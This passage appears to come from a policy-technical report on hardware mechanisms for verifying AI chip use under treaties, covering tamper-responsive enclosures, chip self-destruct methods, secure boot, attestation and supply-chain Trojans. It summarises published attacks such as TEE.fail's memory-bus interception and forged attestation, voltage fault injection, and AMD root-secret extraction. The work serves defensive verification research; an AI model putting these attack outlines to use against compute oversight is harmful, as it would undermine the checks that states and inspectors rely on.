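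The final response, needed for enforcement, is to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

| Method | How it disables the chip | Ease of retrofitting |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | They release stored charge as a voltage surge that damages critical circuits | Good: the main chip needs no redesign |
| Antifuses | A high voltage permanently connects thousands or millions of tiny switches, leaving the chip in a configuration that cannot work | Unsuitable: the designer must build them into the chip |
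| Reactive material | A layer of nanothermite, which burns very hot, destroys parts of the chip when a small electrical pulse ignites it | Uncertain: someone must apply it to the chip's surface |

Capacitors seem the most practical choice for existing chips. Antifuses should be more thorough because they are spread throughout the chip, but they would require a new chip design. Nanothermite is more experimental. Even if a manufacturer could add it to finished chips, data centres would need strong evidence that it would not ignite by accident beside hardware that runs hot.

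All three need an energy source inside the enclosure, because an attacker can cut the external supply. Staat and colleagues treat even a temporary power loss as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitoring system while it was off, so a flat battery would have the same result as an attack. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several layers of batteries. If someone removed an outer battery, the inner ones would trigger the response only after a delay long enough for legitimate maintenance.

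#### Why the trigger is separate

Petrie and colleagues make the detection and response system fully self-contained, so the guarantee processor cannot trigger self-destruction. That processor already monitors the chip, but it also communicates with the outside world and accepts software updates. If it controlled the trigger, anyone who found a flaw in its software or stole the keys that authorise updates could remotely destroy a whole fleet of chips. This separation is particularly important between rival states, because Petrie and Aarne expect that a state might try to use the guarantee mechanism itself for sabotage.

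Separation also prevents an attacker who takes over the guarantee processor from turning off the tamper response. But it limits another of O'Gara and colleagues' proposals, in which different protective mechanisms check and trigger one another. Sensors within the self-contained system could safely do this, but connecting the guarantee processor to the trigger would bring back the risk of remote destruction.

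### What certification shows

FIPS 140-3, the current version of a US government standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. From level 3 upwards, a module is expected to detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. The top two levels can differ greatly. Staat and colleagues describe an Amazon key-management module with level 3 physical security, which had a hard metal case and a switch that erased the secrets when someone removed the cover. The IBM 4767, a level 4 plug-in card, was surrounded by a mesh and had voltage and temperature sensors.

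In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. They did not separate certificates under FIPS 140-3 from those under its predecessor, FIPS 140-2, so fewer than four may meet the current version.

A level 4 certificate is evidence that a module has a strong physical barrier and erases its secrets when someone attacks it. It doesn't show how much defeating the barrier would cost, which the cost model needs. Enforcement would also need the chip to disable itself. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding requirements for high-performance hardware and for side channels (indirect signals, such as power use, that can reveal a secret).

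Another limit of physical protection is that it does not stop attacks through a module's software. Petrie and Aarne mention that researchers broke the IBM 4758, a predecessor of the 4767, and cite a published account of how to extract an encryption key from one. The attack appears to have used the software interface that accepts users' commands, without opening the enclosure. Ross Anderson, whose analysis Staat and colleagues cite, found that the card provided good security against physical attacks.

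An attack of this kind needs access to the card's commands, and repeating it on more cards probably takes few resources. The attack copied a key because the assumption that the commands would never reveal one was wrong, so the case is not evidence that mesh enclosures are weak. But flexHEG's guarantee processor also has to communicate through its enclosure, and it could reveal a key if its software had a similar flaw.

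### Getting the heat out

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a rack of 72 would produce up to 86 kilowatts from its AI chips alone. This heat has to pass through the same barrier that keeps out an attacker's tools.

One option is to put the barrier between the chip and its cooler. Petrie and Aarne say that the barrier would then have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across a layer is

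ΔT = Pt/(κA),

where P is the power, t the thickness, κ the thermal conductivity and A the area. Suppose the chip has an area of 16 square centimetres and the layer is 0.1 mm thick. A typical plastic, with a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would add 375°C. A ceramic with a conductivity of 170 would add less than half a degree. An ordinary plastic foil would therefore cook the chip, and the designer would have to build the sensing tracks into a material more like the ceramic.

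The other option is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and let air or liquid pass through the wall. For air, Petrie and Aarne propose a metal-coated foam with no straight path through it. Radio sensors would monitor the foam's shape to detect tampering. Coolant pipes could pass through a similar protective layer. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a separate liquid at the wall, so no coolant would have to cross it.

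A closed loop looks like the safest of these options because it leaves no channel for inserting a tool. But any pump or pipe inside the enclosure is another part that technicians can't easily repair. Combining liquid cooling with radio sensing would also need new tests, since both published experiments used computers with fans.

### Repairs and false alarms

Ideally, nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it, because an attacker could pass off tampering as maintenance. But the more chips an enclosure contains, the more likely it is that one of them will fail. If each chip has a probability f of failing within a year, and failures are independent, an enclosure of k chips suffers at least one failure with probability

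1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>.

Meta's training run for Llama 3 provides a rough upper figure for f. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Applying that percentage to all 466 interruptions on its 16,000 chips gives 363 in 54 days, or about 15% per chip per year. The real chip failure rate should be lower because some interruptions were planned, some faults were in other components, and a restart may have fixed some faults. The table compares this figure with an assumed rate of 1%.

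| Chips in the enclosure | Chance of a failure within a year if f is 1% | If f is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 15% |
| 8 | 8% | 73% |
| 72 | 52% | More than 99.99% |

A permanently sealed rack could include spare chips. At a 1% annual failure rate, a rack of 72 would lose about three chips over four years, which seems manageable. At 15%, it would lose about 34, nearly half the rack. Petrie and Aarne add that spare chips suit some network layouts better than others. In an NVL72, the chips communicate through central switches, so the rest can keep working if one fails. Google's chips are connected in a grid, where a single failure disrupts routes between other chips.

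If sealing the enclosure permanently is impractical, technicians need an authorised way to open it. Radio sensing has an advantage here because the system can take a new reference reading after a repair. Someone the other parties trust would have to be present for that reading, or the system might accept a tampered interior as normal.

#### The cost of false alarms

Even if each enclosure gave a false alarm only once every 50 years, a fleet of 100,000 would have 2,000 false alarms a year, or more than five a day. For comparison, the Llama 3 training run was interrupted almost nine times a day with 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day, so the false alarms would increase the total by roughly 10%.

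The financial cost of a false alarm depends on the response. If it only erases keys, the owner loses some working time and needs someone to issue new ones. If it destroys the chip, 2,000 false alarms a year cost $138 million, or 2% of the value of the fleet, at $69,000 per chip (the US price of a B300 with its share of the server). Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that flexHEG would become a significant burden if it added more than 1% or 2% to costs in typical circumstances, although regulation might justify 5%. False alarms alone could add that much within a few years. Tamper evidence avoids this expense, which is another reason to prefer it where verification is enough.

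### Where to draw the boundary

The barrier can enclose anything from a single chip to a whole data centre. A barrier around one chip can be added early in the supply chain, and altering the circuits behind it would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam. But the manufacturer has to design it to fit that chip and its cooling, and any confidential data leaving the chip must be encrypted.

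A tray or rack is easier to enclose, especially if the enclosure fits a standard size, and the chips inside can exchange data without sending it across the boundary. But an attacker who gets through a single barrier reaches every chip behind it. To keep the attacker's cost at $20,000 per chip, the figure in the earlier example, opening an enclosure of 72 chips would have to cost $1.44 million. A larger surface also gives designers more opportunities to make a mistake.

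Existing defences for racks and buildings mostly protect against outsiders. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for example, calls for electromagnetically shielded racks for systems that handle protected models, along with secure building construction and entrances that stop an intruder from following an employee inside. These measures help against someone trying to steal a model, but they do much less when the owner is the adversary, because the owner decides who may enter.

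If a treaty uses a building as the boundary, other parties have to help monitor it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes joint monitoring of the entrances through which chips and other materials pass. It says existing fences and cameras should be adequate if the parties can monitor them together, and estimates that this could be ready in less than two years. Such monitoring is meant to stop anyone from secretly removing chips. It would not prevent tampering in a workshop inside the building, so inspectors would still need seals and cameras around the machines.

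Petrie and Aarne think a combination of boundaries is probably useful, with a small barrier protecting the chip and a larger one making it harder to bring tools close. This could also make repairs easier, because technicians could open a tamper-evident rack under supervision and replace a whole sealed unit without opening the barrier around its chip. The rack would not need a self-destruct mechanism, and a false alarm in one unit would destroy only that unit.

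### How much a state would have to spend

Petrie and Aarne judge from the public literature that states can probably get through today's best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. There are rumours of US government projects with more advanced protection, but outsiders can't assess them.

The cost of an attack is likely to change over time. O'Gara and colleagues note that scanning electron microscopes, which can reveal a chip's design, and focused ion beams are becoming cheaper. But if data centres replace their chips about every three years and each new generation fixes the known weaknesses, attackers have to keep developing new methods. Using several different designs at once would have a similar effect, because a successful attack would work on only some of the chips. Both measures mainly increase F, the fixed cost of developing an attack, and do little to increase m once the attacker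 has a working method.

A good test would therefore need to measure both costs. A skilled team could try to defeat a series of identical enclosures. The first success would give an estimate of F, and later ones would give an estimate of m. The published radio tests measured whether a system detected a needle, which is only one part of such a test. O'Gara and colleagues said in 2025 that existing protections had not yet been extensively tested on the kinds of chips used for AI training.

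Petrie and Aarne propose starting with a tamper-evident enclosure that data centres could begin using within one to three years. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years of work, and recommend that an independent team try to break the result. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether tamper-responsive enclosures that resist attacks by a state are feasible. But a rival state would have little reason to trust that judgement without seeing the evidence.

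## Keys, boot code and attestation inside the chip

An enclosure keeps tools away from a chip, but it can't show what software the chip is running. To show that, the chip has to start in a known state, record what it loads and sign the record with a key that exists nowhere else. An attacker who controls the first program to run can falsify everything that follows, so the later steps depend on that program being trustworthy.

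Nvidia's H100 already contains most of the necessary parts. Nvidia publishes little about how they work, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the sequence in which they operate from patents, open-source driver code and experiments.

### From power-on to a trusted claim

When the chip powers on, it runs a small program that its manufacturer built permanently into the silicon. This boot code can't be replaced, but it can't be repaired either, so the security of the whole startup sequence depends on it having no serious errors. Some Nvidia boards add a separate security controller, made by Microchip, that independently checks the first firmware to load, so an error in either the boot code or the controller alone is not enough to let false firmware through.

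In secure boot, the boot code loads firmware from rewritable storage and checks the manufacturer's signature on it. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way. Secure boot assumes that only the manufacturer can produce valid signatures and that an attacker can't make the processor skip the check. The second assumption sometimes fails. Petrie and Aarne note that disturbing the supply voltage of a chip without countermeasures can make an invalid signature pass.

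A firmware version's signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in it, so an owner could reinstall the flawed version and exploit it. With rollback protection, the device stores a minimum version number in protected memory and refuses anything older. This works as long as the owner can't reset the number.

AMD's server processors have a different form of rollback protection, in which old firmware may still run but receives a different key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how it works. Each processor contains a root secret, s<sub>255</sub>, from which it computes a series of further secrets:

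s<sub>i−1</sub> = H(s<sub>i</sub>).

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fixed-length output and is practically impossible to reverse. Firmware with version number v gets a key based on s<sub>v</sub>. Suppose a flaw in version 7 exposes its secret, s<sub>7</sub>. The attacker can apply H to s<sub>7</sub> to get s<sub>6</sub>, but would have to reverse H to get s<sub>8</sub>. A verifier who requires version 8 is therefore safe from the flaw in version 7. But anyone who learns s<sub>255</sub> can compute the secret for every version, including future ones, so the scheme assumes that the firmware can never access the root secret.

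The H100 also has its own secret key, the Device Identity Key. Nvidia burns it into the chip during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. The assumption is that no copy exists at the factory and that nobody can extract the key later.

During start-up, the chip computes a hash, called a measurement, of each important piece of firmware and configuration. Changing a single character of the firmware changes its measurement completely. The H100 combines some of the measurements with its built-in secret to produce an attestation key, which signs the final report. Relying on the measurements assumes that the code doing the measuring is sound and that the software hasn't changed since the chip measured it, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program doesn't change the earlier measurement.

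The attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component. To check it, a verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key back to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised machine could supply a false one. It also uses an online Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Finally, it compares the hashes in the report with Nvidia's list of approved values.

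The verifier has to assume that Nvidia's root key is safe, that its online services give correct answers and that the approved software is free of dangerous flaws. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) emphasize in *AMD SEV-SNP* that a measurement identifies software without showing how it behaves, so attestation would confirm a program's identity even if it had a backdoor. Depending on one American company would also be a political problem between rival states. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacture of flexHEG devices could publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that others can compare the tables.

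### Nvidia's confidential computing

Nvidia sells these functions as GPU confidential computing (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of AI chip it makes). It is meant for customers who rent a cloud computer and don't want the operator to read their data. The AI chip can't provide this protection without a server processor that has a TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The customer's software runs on that processor in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the operator doesn't have.

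The virtual machine and the AI chip agree on temporary keys and use them to encrypt the data they exchange. A firewall on the chip stops the operator from reading the chip's protected memory and most of its control settings. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million positions in the H100's control space. With the protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has not documented what most of these settings do.

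Gu and colleagues also found that the chip encrypts the contents of management commands but not all the information about them, so an operator might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported this to Nvidia. Because these commands manage the chip rather than carry out its calculations, it is unclear whether interfering with them would help anyone falsify a record of a training run.

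#### How a training record depends on the server processor

The AI chip's attestation covers its hardware, firmware and driver, but not the training program, so evidence about the program comes from the server processor. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security on combining the evidence from both chips. In EQTY Lab's method, keys in both chips sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with complete logs can check them against the signatures.

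This method could produce useful evidence soon, because it needs no new hardware. But a claim about training can be no more reliable than the server processor's TEE. The method also can't enforce a rule, since the owner can always run different software without the TEE.

#### Excluded attacks

Neither the AI chip's protection nor the server processor's is meant to keep the machine available, and an operator can switch it off at any time. Nvidia's threat model includes an operator who intercepts traffic between the two chips, replaces firmware or removes the AI chip from the server. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections or memory inside.

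According to Gu and colleagues, data has to be unencrypted in the AI chip's memory while the chip uses it, but this memory is inside the chip's package. They think getting at it would be difficult and would carry a high risk of destroying the chip. The server processor's main memory is more exposed because it consists of separate modules that plug into the circuit board.

Server processor makers deal with this exposure by trusting whoever houses the machine. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design treats a cloud company's software as hostile but relies on the company not to physically attack the hardware. This may be reasonable for a customer who has chosen a reputable cloud company, but it is a poor assumption for a hardware-enabled guarantee, because the company housing the machine may be the attacker.

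### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had intercepted a server's memory traffic for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. Until then, defenders could argue that this took an expensive laboratory, and an earlier academic paper had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. The researchers obtained the attestation key of an Intel machine that had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. With this key they could sign false reports about software running on any computer, with no TEE involved.

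Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, were already public and also required a device between the processor and its memory. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both as specific to third-generation Xeon processors with the older DDR4 memory. The TEE.fail attack works on the newer DDR5 memory, so it can be used against the latest Intel and AMD confidential virtual machines, the researchers told SecurityWeek.

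On AMD processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that belonged to software inside a confidential virtual machine, rather than AMD's own attestation key. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's TEEs hold the attestation key in main memory, while AMD has a separate security processor sign reports. AMD's arrangement is safer for the attestation key, but it doesn't protect other keys that the software uses. For example, the temporary key that signs a training log in EQTY Lab's method could be exposed in the same way if software in the virtual machine held it.

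The attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation. The researchers presented a genuine attestation from an AI chip in a different computer as if it came from their own, then ran AI workloads with no TEE protection while passing the checks. They only had to falsify the server processor's statement about which machine the chip belonged to, and didn't have to open an AI chip or extract its key.

In the 2026 attack, Shen and Qin used only software, without touching the memory wires, to reach the root secret of a Milan-generation AMD EPYC processor, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. This is the secret s<sub>255</sub> in the formula above, so they could forge a valid report for any firmware version. The attack requires complete control of the server's software and stored firmware, which a machine's owner already has.

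| | TEE.fail | Root secret on AMD Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Physical access to the memory connection and control of the operating system | Control of the server's software and stored firmware |
| Equipment | Less than $1,000 | No special hardware |
| Affected products | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD's Zen 5 EPYC | AMD's EPYC 7003 series |
| Result | False Intel reports, stolen software keys on AMD, misuse of Nvidia attestation | False AMD reports for any firmware version |
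| Assumption that failed | No attacker can reach the memory connection | Old firmware cannot expose the root secret |
| Maker's response | Intel and AMD: physical attacks of this kind are out of scope | AMD on the first stage: mitigated in 2021 |

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for the TEE.fail attack. Intel told the researchers behind the attack that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. It also reported that the researchers advise adding software protections, although these would probably be expensive.

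Modern firmware does not rule out the Milan attack if the attacker can install old firmware, as Shen and Qin assume. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first stage as a legacy attack that is impossible on modern firmware, but an attacker who extracts the root secret using old firmware can then sign reports that appear to come from a fully updated machine. For some workstation processors, AMD recommends controls that prevent unauthorised changes to the stored firmware. These would do little to stop an attacker who owns the machine and can authorise the changes.

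Chip makers sometimes do address physical attacks. AMD offers firmware updates against a different physical attack in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considers that attack outside its threat model too. Asad and colleagues describe another AMD update that checks for a form of memory tampering at start-up and records the result in the attestation report. These cases suggest that makers will defend against an owner when a firmware update is enough. Correcting the weakness behind TEE.fail, however, would require new hardware.

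### Why deterministic encryption is weak

Sakurai identifies deterministic memory encryption as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. The processor computes the encrypted data c from a secret key K, a memory address a and the original data m:

c = E<sub>K</sub>(a, m).

The address is an input to the encryption, so identical data produces different ciphertext at different addresses, but always the same ciphertext at the same address until the key changes.

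Suppose one location can contain only "yes" or "no". An observer who can't decrypt anything still sees two patterns and knows when the value changes. If the observer learns the value at one moment, they can work out the value at every other moment. Larger pieces of data are safer because they have more possible values, but programs also handle many small, predictable pieces.

A longer key doesn't help, because the encrypted data still repeats. AMD moved from 128-bit to 256-bit keys after Milan, and TEE.fail still worked. AMD's newer processors also have ciphertext hiding, which prevents the operator's software from reading the encrypted data, but someone connected to the memory wires can still see it. The Hacker News reported that the key leaked through memory traffic even when the software was written so that its running time would not reveal it.

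### Remedies

#### Fresh values and integrity checks

The direct remedy is to include a value r that changes with every write:

c = E<sub>K</sub>(a, r, m).

An older version of Intel's SGX for personal computers used a fresh value each time it encrypted data, so the same data looked different each time. The processor needs that value again to decrypt the data, so storing the values takes up space. Chuang and colleagues say that the move to deterministic encryption, which doesn't use fresh values, allowed the protected memory to grow from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

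Encryption doesn't prevent someone from changing data in memory or replacing it with an older encrypted copy. To detect changes, the processor can store a short check value computed with a secret key. To detect an old copy, it also needs a trustworthy record of which version is the latest. SEV-SNP has a table that stops the operator's software from substituting memory pages, but it doesn't authenticate everything that travels along the wires between the processor and memory.

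As a rough illustration, suppose each 64-byte block of data needs an 8-byte changing value and an 8-byte check value. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, this protection information would take up 16 gigabytes, leaving 64 for data. Extra reads and writes would also slow the chip down. Both effects help explain why makers of large processors avoid full protection.

#### Memory inside the package

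Putting memory inside the chip's package removes the exposed connection. AI chips are already built this way for speed. Protecting memory could be even easier for a guarantee processor, since it might need only a small amount for its keys and most sensitive calculations. It could keep these on its own chip and use more computationally intensive encryption for anything stored elsewhere.

Two studies differ on how well current AI chips protect their memory. Asad and Grunseid write in a 2026 performance study that Nvidia's protection also encrypts data in the AI chip's memory, which conflicts with Gu and colleagues' description. The two teams worked with different generations of chip, but Gu and colleagues studied the security design, whereas Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection worked. It therefore seems safer to assume that an attacker who gets inside the package could read the data, and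 to rely on the secure enclosure to prevent that.

#### Separate keys for each device

A stolen key does less damage if it belongs to only one device. Chuang and colleagues showed the risk of sharing a key on Secret, a blockchain network whose participants all held the same master key inside their TEEs. They obtained the key by attacking a single machine and could then break the confidentiality of the whole network.

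Separate keys also make it harder to attack many chips. To hide forbidden work on 10,000 chips, an owner would need a false report from each one. If verifiers expect every report to carry a different registered key, the owner has to extract 10,000 keys, whereas one is enough if they accept any genuine key. Verifiers can also look for a key whose reports describe more work than one chip could do, a sign that someone may have copied it. Separate keys help less against an attack that needs only software, such as the Milan attack, because it might be easy to repeat on every chip.

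The flexHEG design needs some keys that several devices share. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed protocol for setting up a cluster, each device creates a random session key for its outgoing data and sends the key to every approved recipient. This is more efficient than creating a separate key for each pair of devices, but a compromised recipient could read the sender's traffic or imitate the sender. Imitation would be easier to detect if the sender occasionally signed with its private key, which recipients never receive.

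#### Redundant checks

To protect secure boot against induced faults, a chip can check a signature several times. If a disturbance has a probability q of making the chip skip one check, and the checks fail independently, the probability of skipping all k checks is q<sup>k</sup>. With q at 1%, an attacker would need about 100 attempts on average to defeat one check and a million to defeat three. At one attempt per second, defeating one check would take less than two minutes on average, and defeating three would take almost 12 days.

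The real improvement may be smaller because a single disturbance could affect all three checks. Running the checks at different times or on different circuits makes this less likely. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would compare results and take a majority vote. They warn that this might also increase the risk of someone using one compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

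#### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program has a specified property for every possible input, instead of testing a sample of them. It suits boot code and signature checks because they are short and have a clear purpose. Petrie and Aarne report that some security logic on Nvidia's chips appears to have been formally verified.

A proof applies only to the property and the system it specifies. AMD's Milan processors protected their most sensitive built-in values against reading but not properly against writing. A proof about the firmware alone would not have revealed this flaw, but one that included the hardware might have. Similarly, in TEE.fail, software whose timing was safe ran on hardware that leaked information in another way.

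### What encryption costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much Nvidia's protection reduces performance on a server with eight B200 chips and Intel's TDX. They ran each workload on the same machine with the protection on and off. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if confidential computing appears to reduce performance only slightly, but their method is fair.

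| Workload | Performance lost |
|---|---|
| Running a large model on four chips, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips, well configured | About 3% |
| Running a model on one chip with standard software settings | About 35% to 39% |
| Running a model on one chip with improved software | Less than 1% |
| Training on eight chips | 10% to 13% |

The protection barely affects calculations. Most of the slowdown comes from communication. Sending one instruction from the server processor to the AI chip took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test, each step of running a model needed about 181 instructions, and protection increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. With the instructions bundled together, protection increased it only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

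Training loses more performance because the chips must encrypt the intermediate results they constantly exchange. Bundling instructions doesn't avoid this. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, so their result may not apply to a frontier training run on thousands of chips. Even a 10% performance loss is well above the 5% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne thought regulation might justify, although they suggested 20% might be acceptable with high-level political or corporate support.

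#### Checking the flexHEG estimate

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of the cost of encryption for an H100 starts from the AES-256 encryption method. It processes data in 14 rounds with about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. They add half as much again for checking that nobody has changed the data, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second, so encrypting B bytes per second takes a share of

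75B/(1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>).

The next table applies this formula to the H100's three main connections. The last column uses 84 operations per byte, the result without rounding 56 down to 50.

| Connection | Data per second | Share at 75 operations per byte | Share at 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, between AI chips | 900 gigabytes | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| The chip's own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11.4% | 12.7% |
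| PCIe, to the server and wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.48% | 0.54% |

The results agree with Petrie and Aarne's rounded figures of 3%, 11% and 0.5%. Their printed calculation for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second, which would give 11%. The stated 0.5% follows from 128 gigabytes per second, the figure they give for PCIe elsewhere.

These percentages are rough estimates of how much hardware the encryption would need, not how much it would slow the chip. They are also based on treating encryption operations as equivalent to the simple arithmetic that AI chips do best. A dedicated encryption circuit could be much more efficient. It could also do most of the work before the data arrives, because the proposed method, AES-GCM, computes a stream of secret values and then combines them with the data. But the circuit must never use the same starting value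 twice with one key, or an attacker might be able to forge messages.

The hardware needed to encrypt NVLink traffic may be equivalent to 3% or 4% of an H100, but encrypted communication slowed training on Blackwell B200s by 10% to 13%, so the time lost has to be measured separately from the amount of hardware. A flexHEG interlock with purpose-built circuits might do better, but it would need a similar test. If full protection proved too slow, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking the authenticity of a random portion of the data, which would take a small fraction of the computation.

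The network card looks like the better place for the interlock, because encrypting PCIe traffic takes an estimated less than a twentieth of the hardware needed to encrypt the chip's memory. The secure enclosure would then have to protect all the faster connections behind the interlock.

### Open roots of trust

Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer AMD's security processor because the company keeps its design secret. An open design would let rival states and independent researchers look for similar flaws before anyone manufactures the chip. Two projects offer open designs. The non-profit lowRISC manages OpenTitan, a design for a complete security processor that can be a separate chip or part of a larger one. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, a block that goes inside data-centre chips. It measures the firmware at start-up and provides the keys for attestation.

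Caliptra seems the better fit for a future AI chip with a built-in guarantee mechanism, since it is meant to be integrated into such chips. OpenTitan could be more useful for a retrofitted device, where the guarantee processor is a separate component. Neither could do the whole job of a guarantee processor, because rechecking an AI chip's calculations takes far more computing power than checking signatures. Either open root of trust would instead start the guarantee processor safely and protect its identity key.

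An open root of trust also makes only one part of the chip open. The company that builds it into a chip still designs the surrounding power supply, storage and connections, and an error there could expose a key even if the root of trust is sound. Outsiders could therefore be unable to audit most of an AI chip even if its root of trust is open. A separate guarantee processor with a fully open design would avoid much of this problem.

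The permanent boot code needs extra careful review because it can't be updated. If a future quantum computer broke the signature method built into it, the owner would have to replace the chip. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that would resist such a computer and mention that zeroRISC, a company that develops products based on OpenTitan, has worked on them for secure boot. Reviewers would also need evidence that the factory followed the published design, because publishing it doesn't prevent a secret change to the finished chip.

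## Overseeing design and manufacture

The protections inside a chip depend on a sound design and on the factory following it. If either fails, an attacker can defeat the protections without opening an enclosure.

### How a weakness could enter before sale

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, divides a chip's life into eight stages: concept, design, integration of parts from different suppliers, manufacturing, testing, provisioning (loading keys and other data), use and end of life. Its main example is the hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit that usually stays inactive until a rare combination of inputs triggers it. According to the paper, someone can add a Trojan to a chip only during design, integration or manufacturing. Other weaknesses can enter earlier or later.

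| Weakness | Access it needs | Cost and reach | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed specification | Influence over a standard or design | One change affects every chip built to it | The authors wanted the design to be secure |
| Hardware Trojan | Design files, or the masks (stencils) that print them onto silicon | One change affects every chip made from the altered files | The factory's files match the approved design |
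| Altered fabrication | Control of the factory's process | One change can affect a whole batch | The factory follows its normal process |
| Swapped part | Handling of components before or during assembly | The attacker pays again for each device | The installed part is the one that passed the tests |

Rekhi and colleagues rate the Trojan threat at 10 if everyone in a position to insert one works together. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, because a designer knows the chip well enough to choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to hit. The scores rank the threats but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Rekhi and colleagues also treat testing as critical, since a corrupt test site would let bad chips through. Provisioning a guarantee processor deserves similar care, because someone could copy its identity key at that stage.

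The risk of swapped or missing parts depends on how the guarantee processor is combined with the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that if both are on the same piece of silicon, one set of masks produces them together, and it is harder to divert AI chips before they receive a guarantee processor. A retrofitted processor is added after the AI chip is made, so its supply chain may need more protection.

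### Two precedents for suspicion

A flawed specification is the hardest of these weaknesses to find by inspection, because the finished chip matches its design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, deliberately weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, though the evidence for the two is quite different.

The US government adopted the DES cipher in 1977. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA and did not explain how it had chosen certain tables of numbers, so many cryptographers suspected a backdoor. But when academics published a powerful attack around 1990, the tables resisted it unusually well, and IBM later said its designers had already known about the attack. The documented weakness of DES was its key length of only 56 bits, which was public from the start. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in less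 than three days. The claim that the NSA favoured a short key so that it could read other people's messages is speculation.

Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers that software uses to make keys, and it relies on two fixed constants. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed mathematically that whoever chose the constants could also have kept a secret number that makes the output predictable. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on leaked documents, that the NSA had planted such a backdoor, and NIST dropped the generator from its recommendations the following year. Nobody has published the secret number, so the NSA's possession of it is still an inference, though the evidence for it is much stronger than for the suspicion about the DES tables.

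Outside reviewers could not easily tell that an unexplained constant hid a defence in one standard and probably a backdoor in the other. A rival state would therefore have good reason to reject any flexHEG design with similar gaps in its explanation.

### Three routes to a trusted design

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to reach a design that rivals would accept. Reviewing an existing design looks the cheapest and fastest of these, but manufacturers design commercial security modules to resist weaker attackers, rush them to market, and often integrate them so tightly with their own products that competitors can't copy them. Open roots of trust avoid many of these problems, though reviewers still may not learn why the designers rejected the alternatives.

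In a joint design, the participants have to justify each choice to one another as they make it. Aarne and Petrie think this may be particularly necessary for the secure enclosure, because physical protection is a less established science than cryptography and reviewers can't easily prove that it works. A joint project takes longer, and every participating state learns exactly how the enclosure works. A state could also give a reasonable-sounding justification for a material that it secretly knows how to defeat.

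The third route is redundancy. Two opposing blocs each design and manufacture a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device locks down if the processors' outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor then achieves little unless the other has a matching one. Countries outside both blocs can also trust the device if they believe the blocs are not colluding. The part that compares the outputs still needs an enclosure that both sides trust, which could be one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie accept that redundancy adds overhead, but expect that an increase from 5% to 10%, for example, would not make the proposal unworkable.

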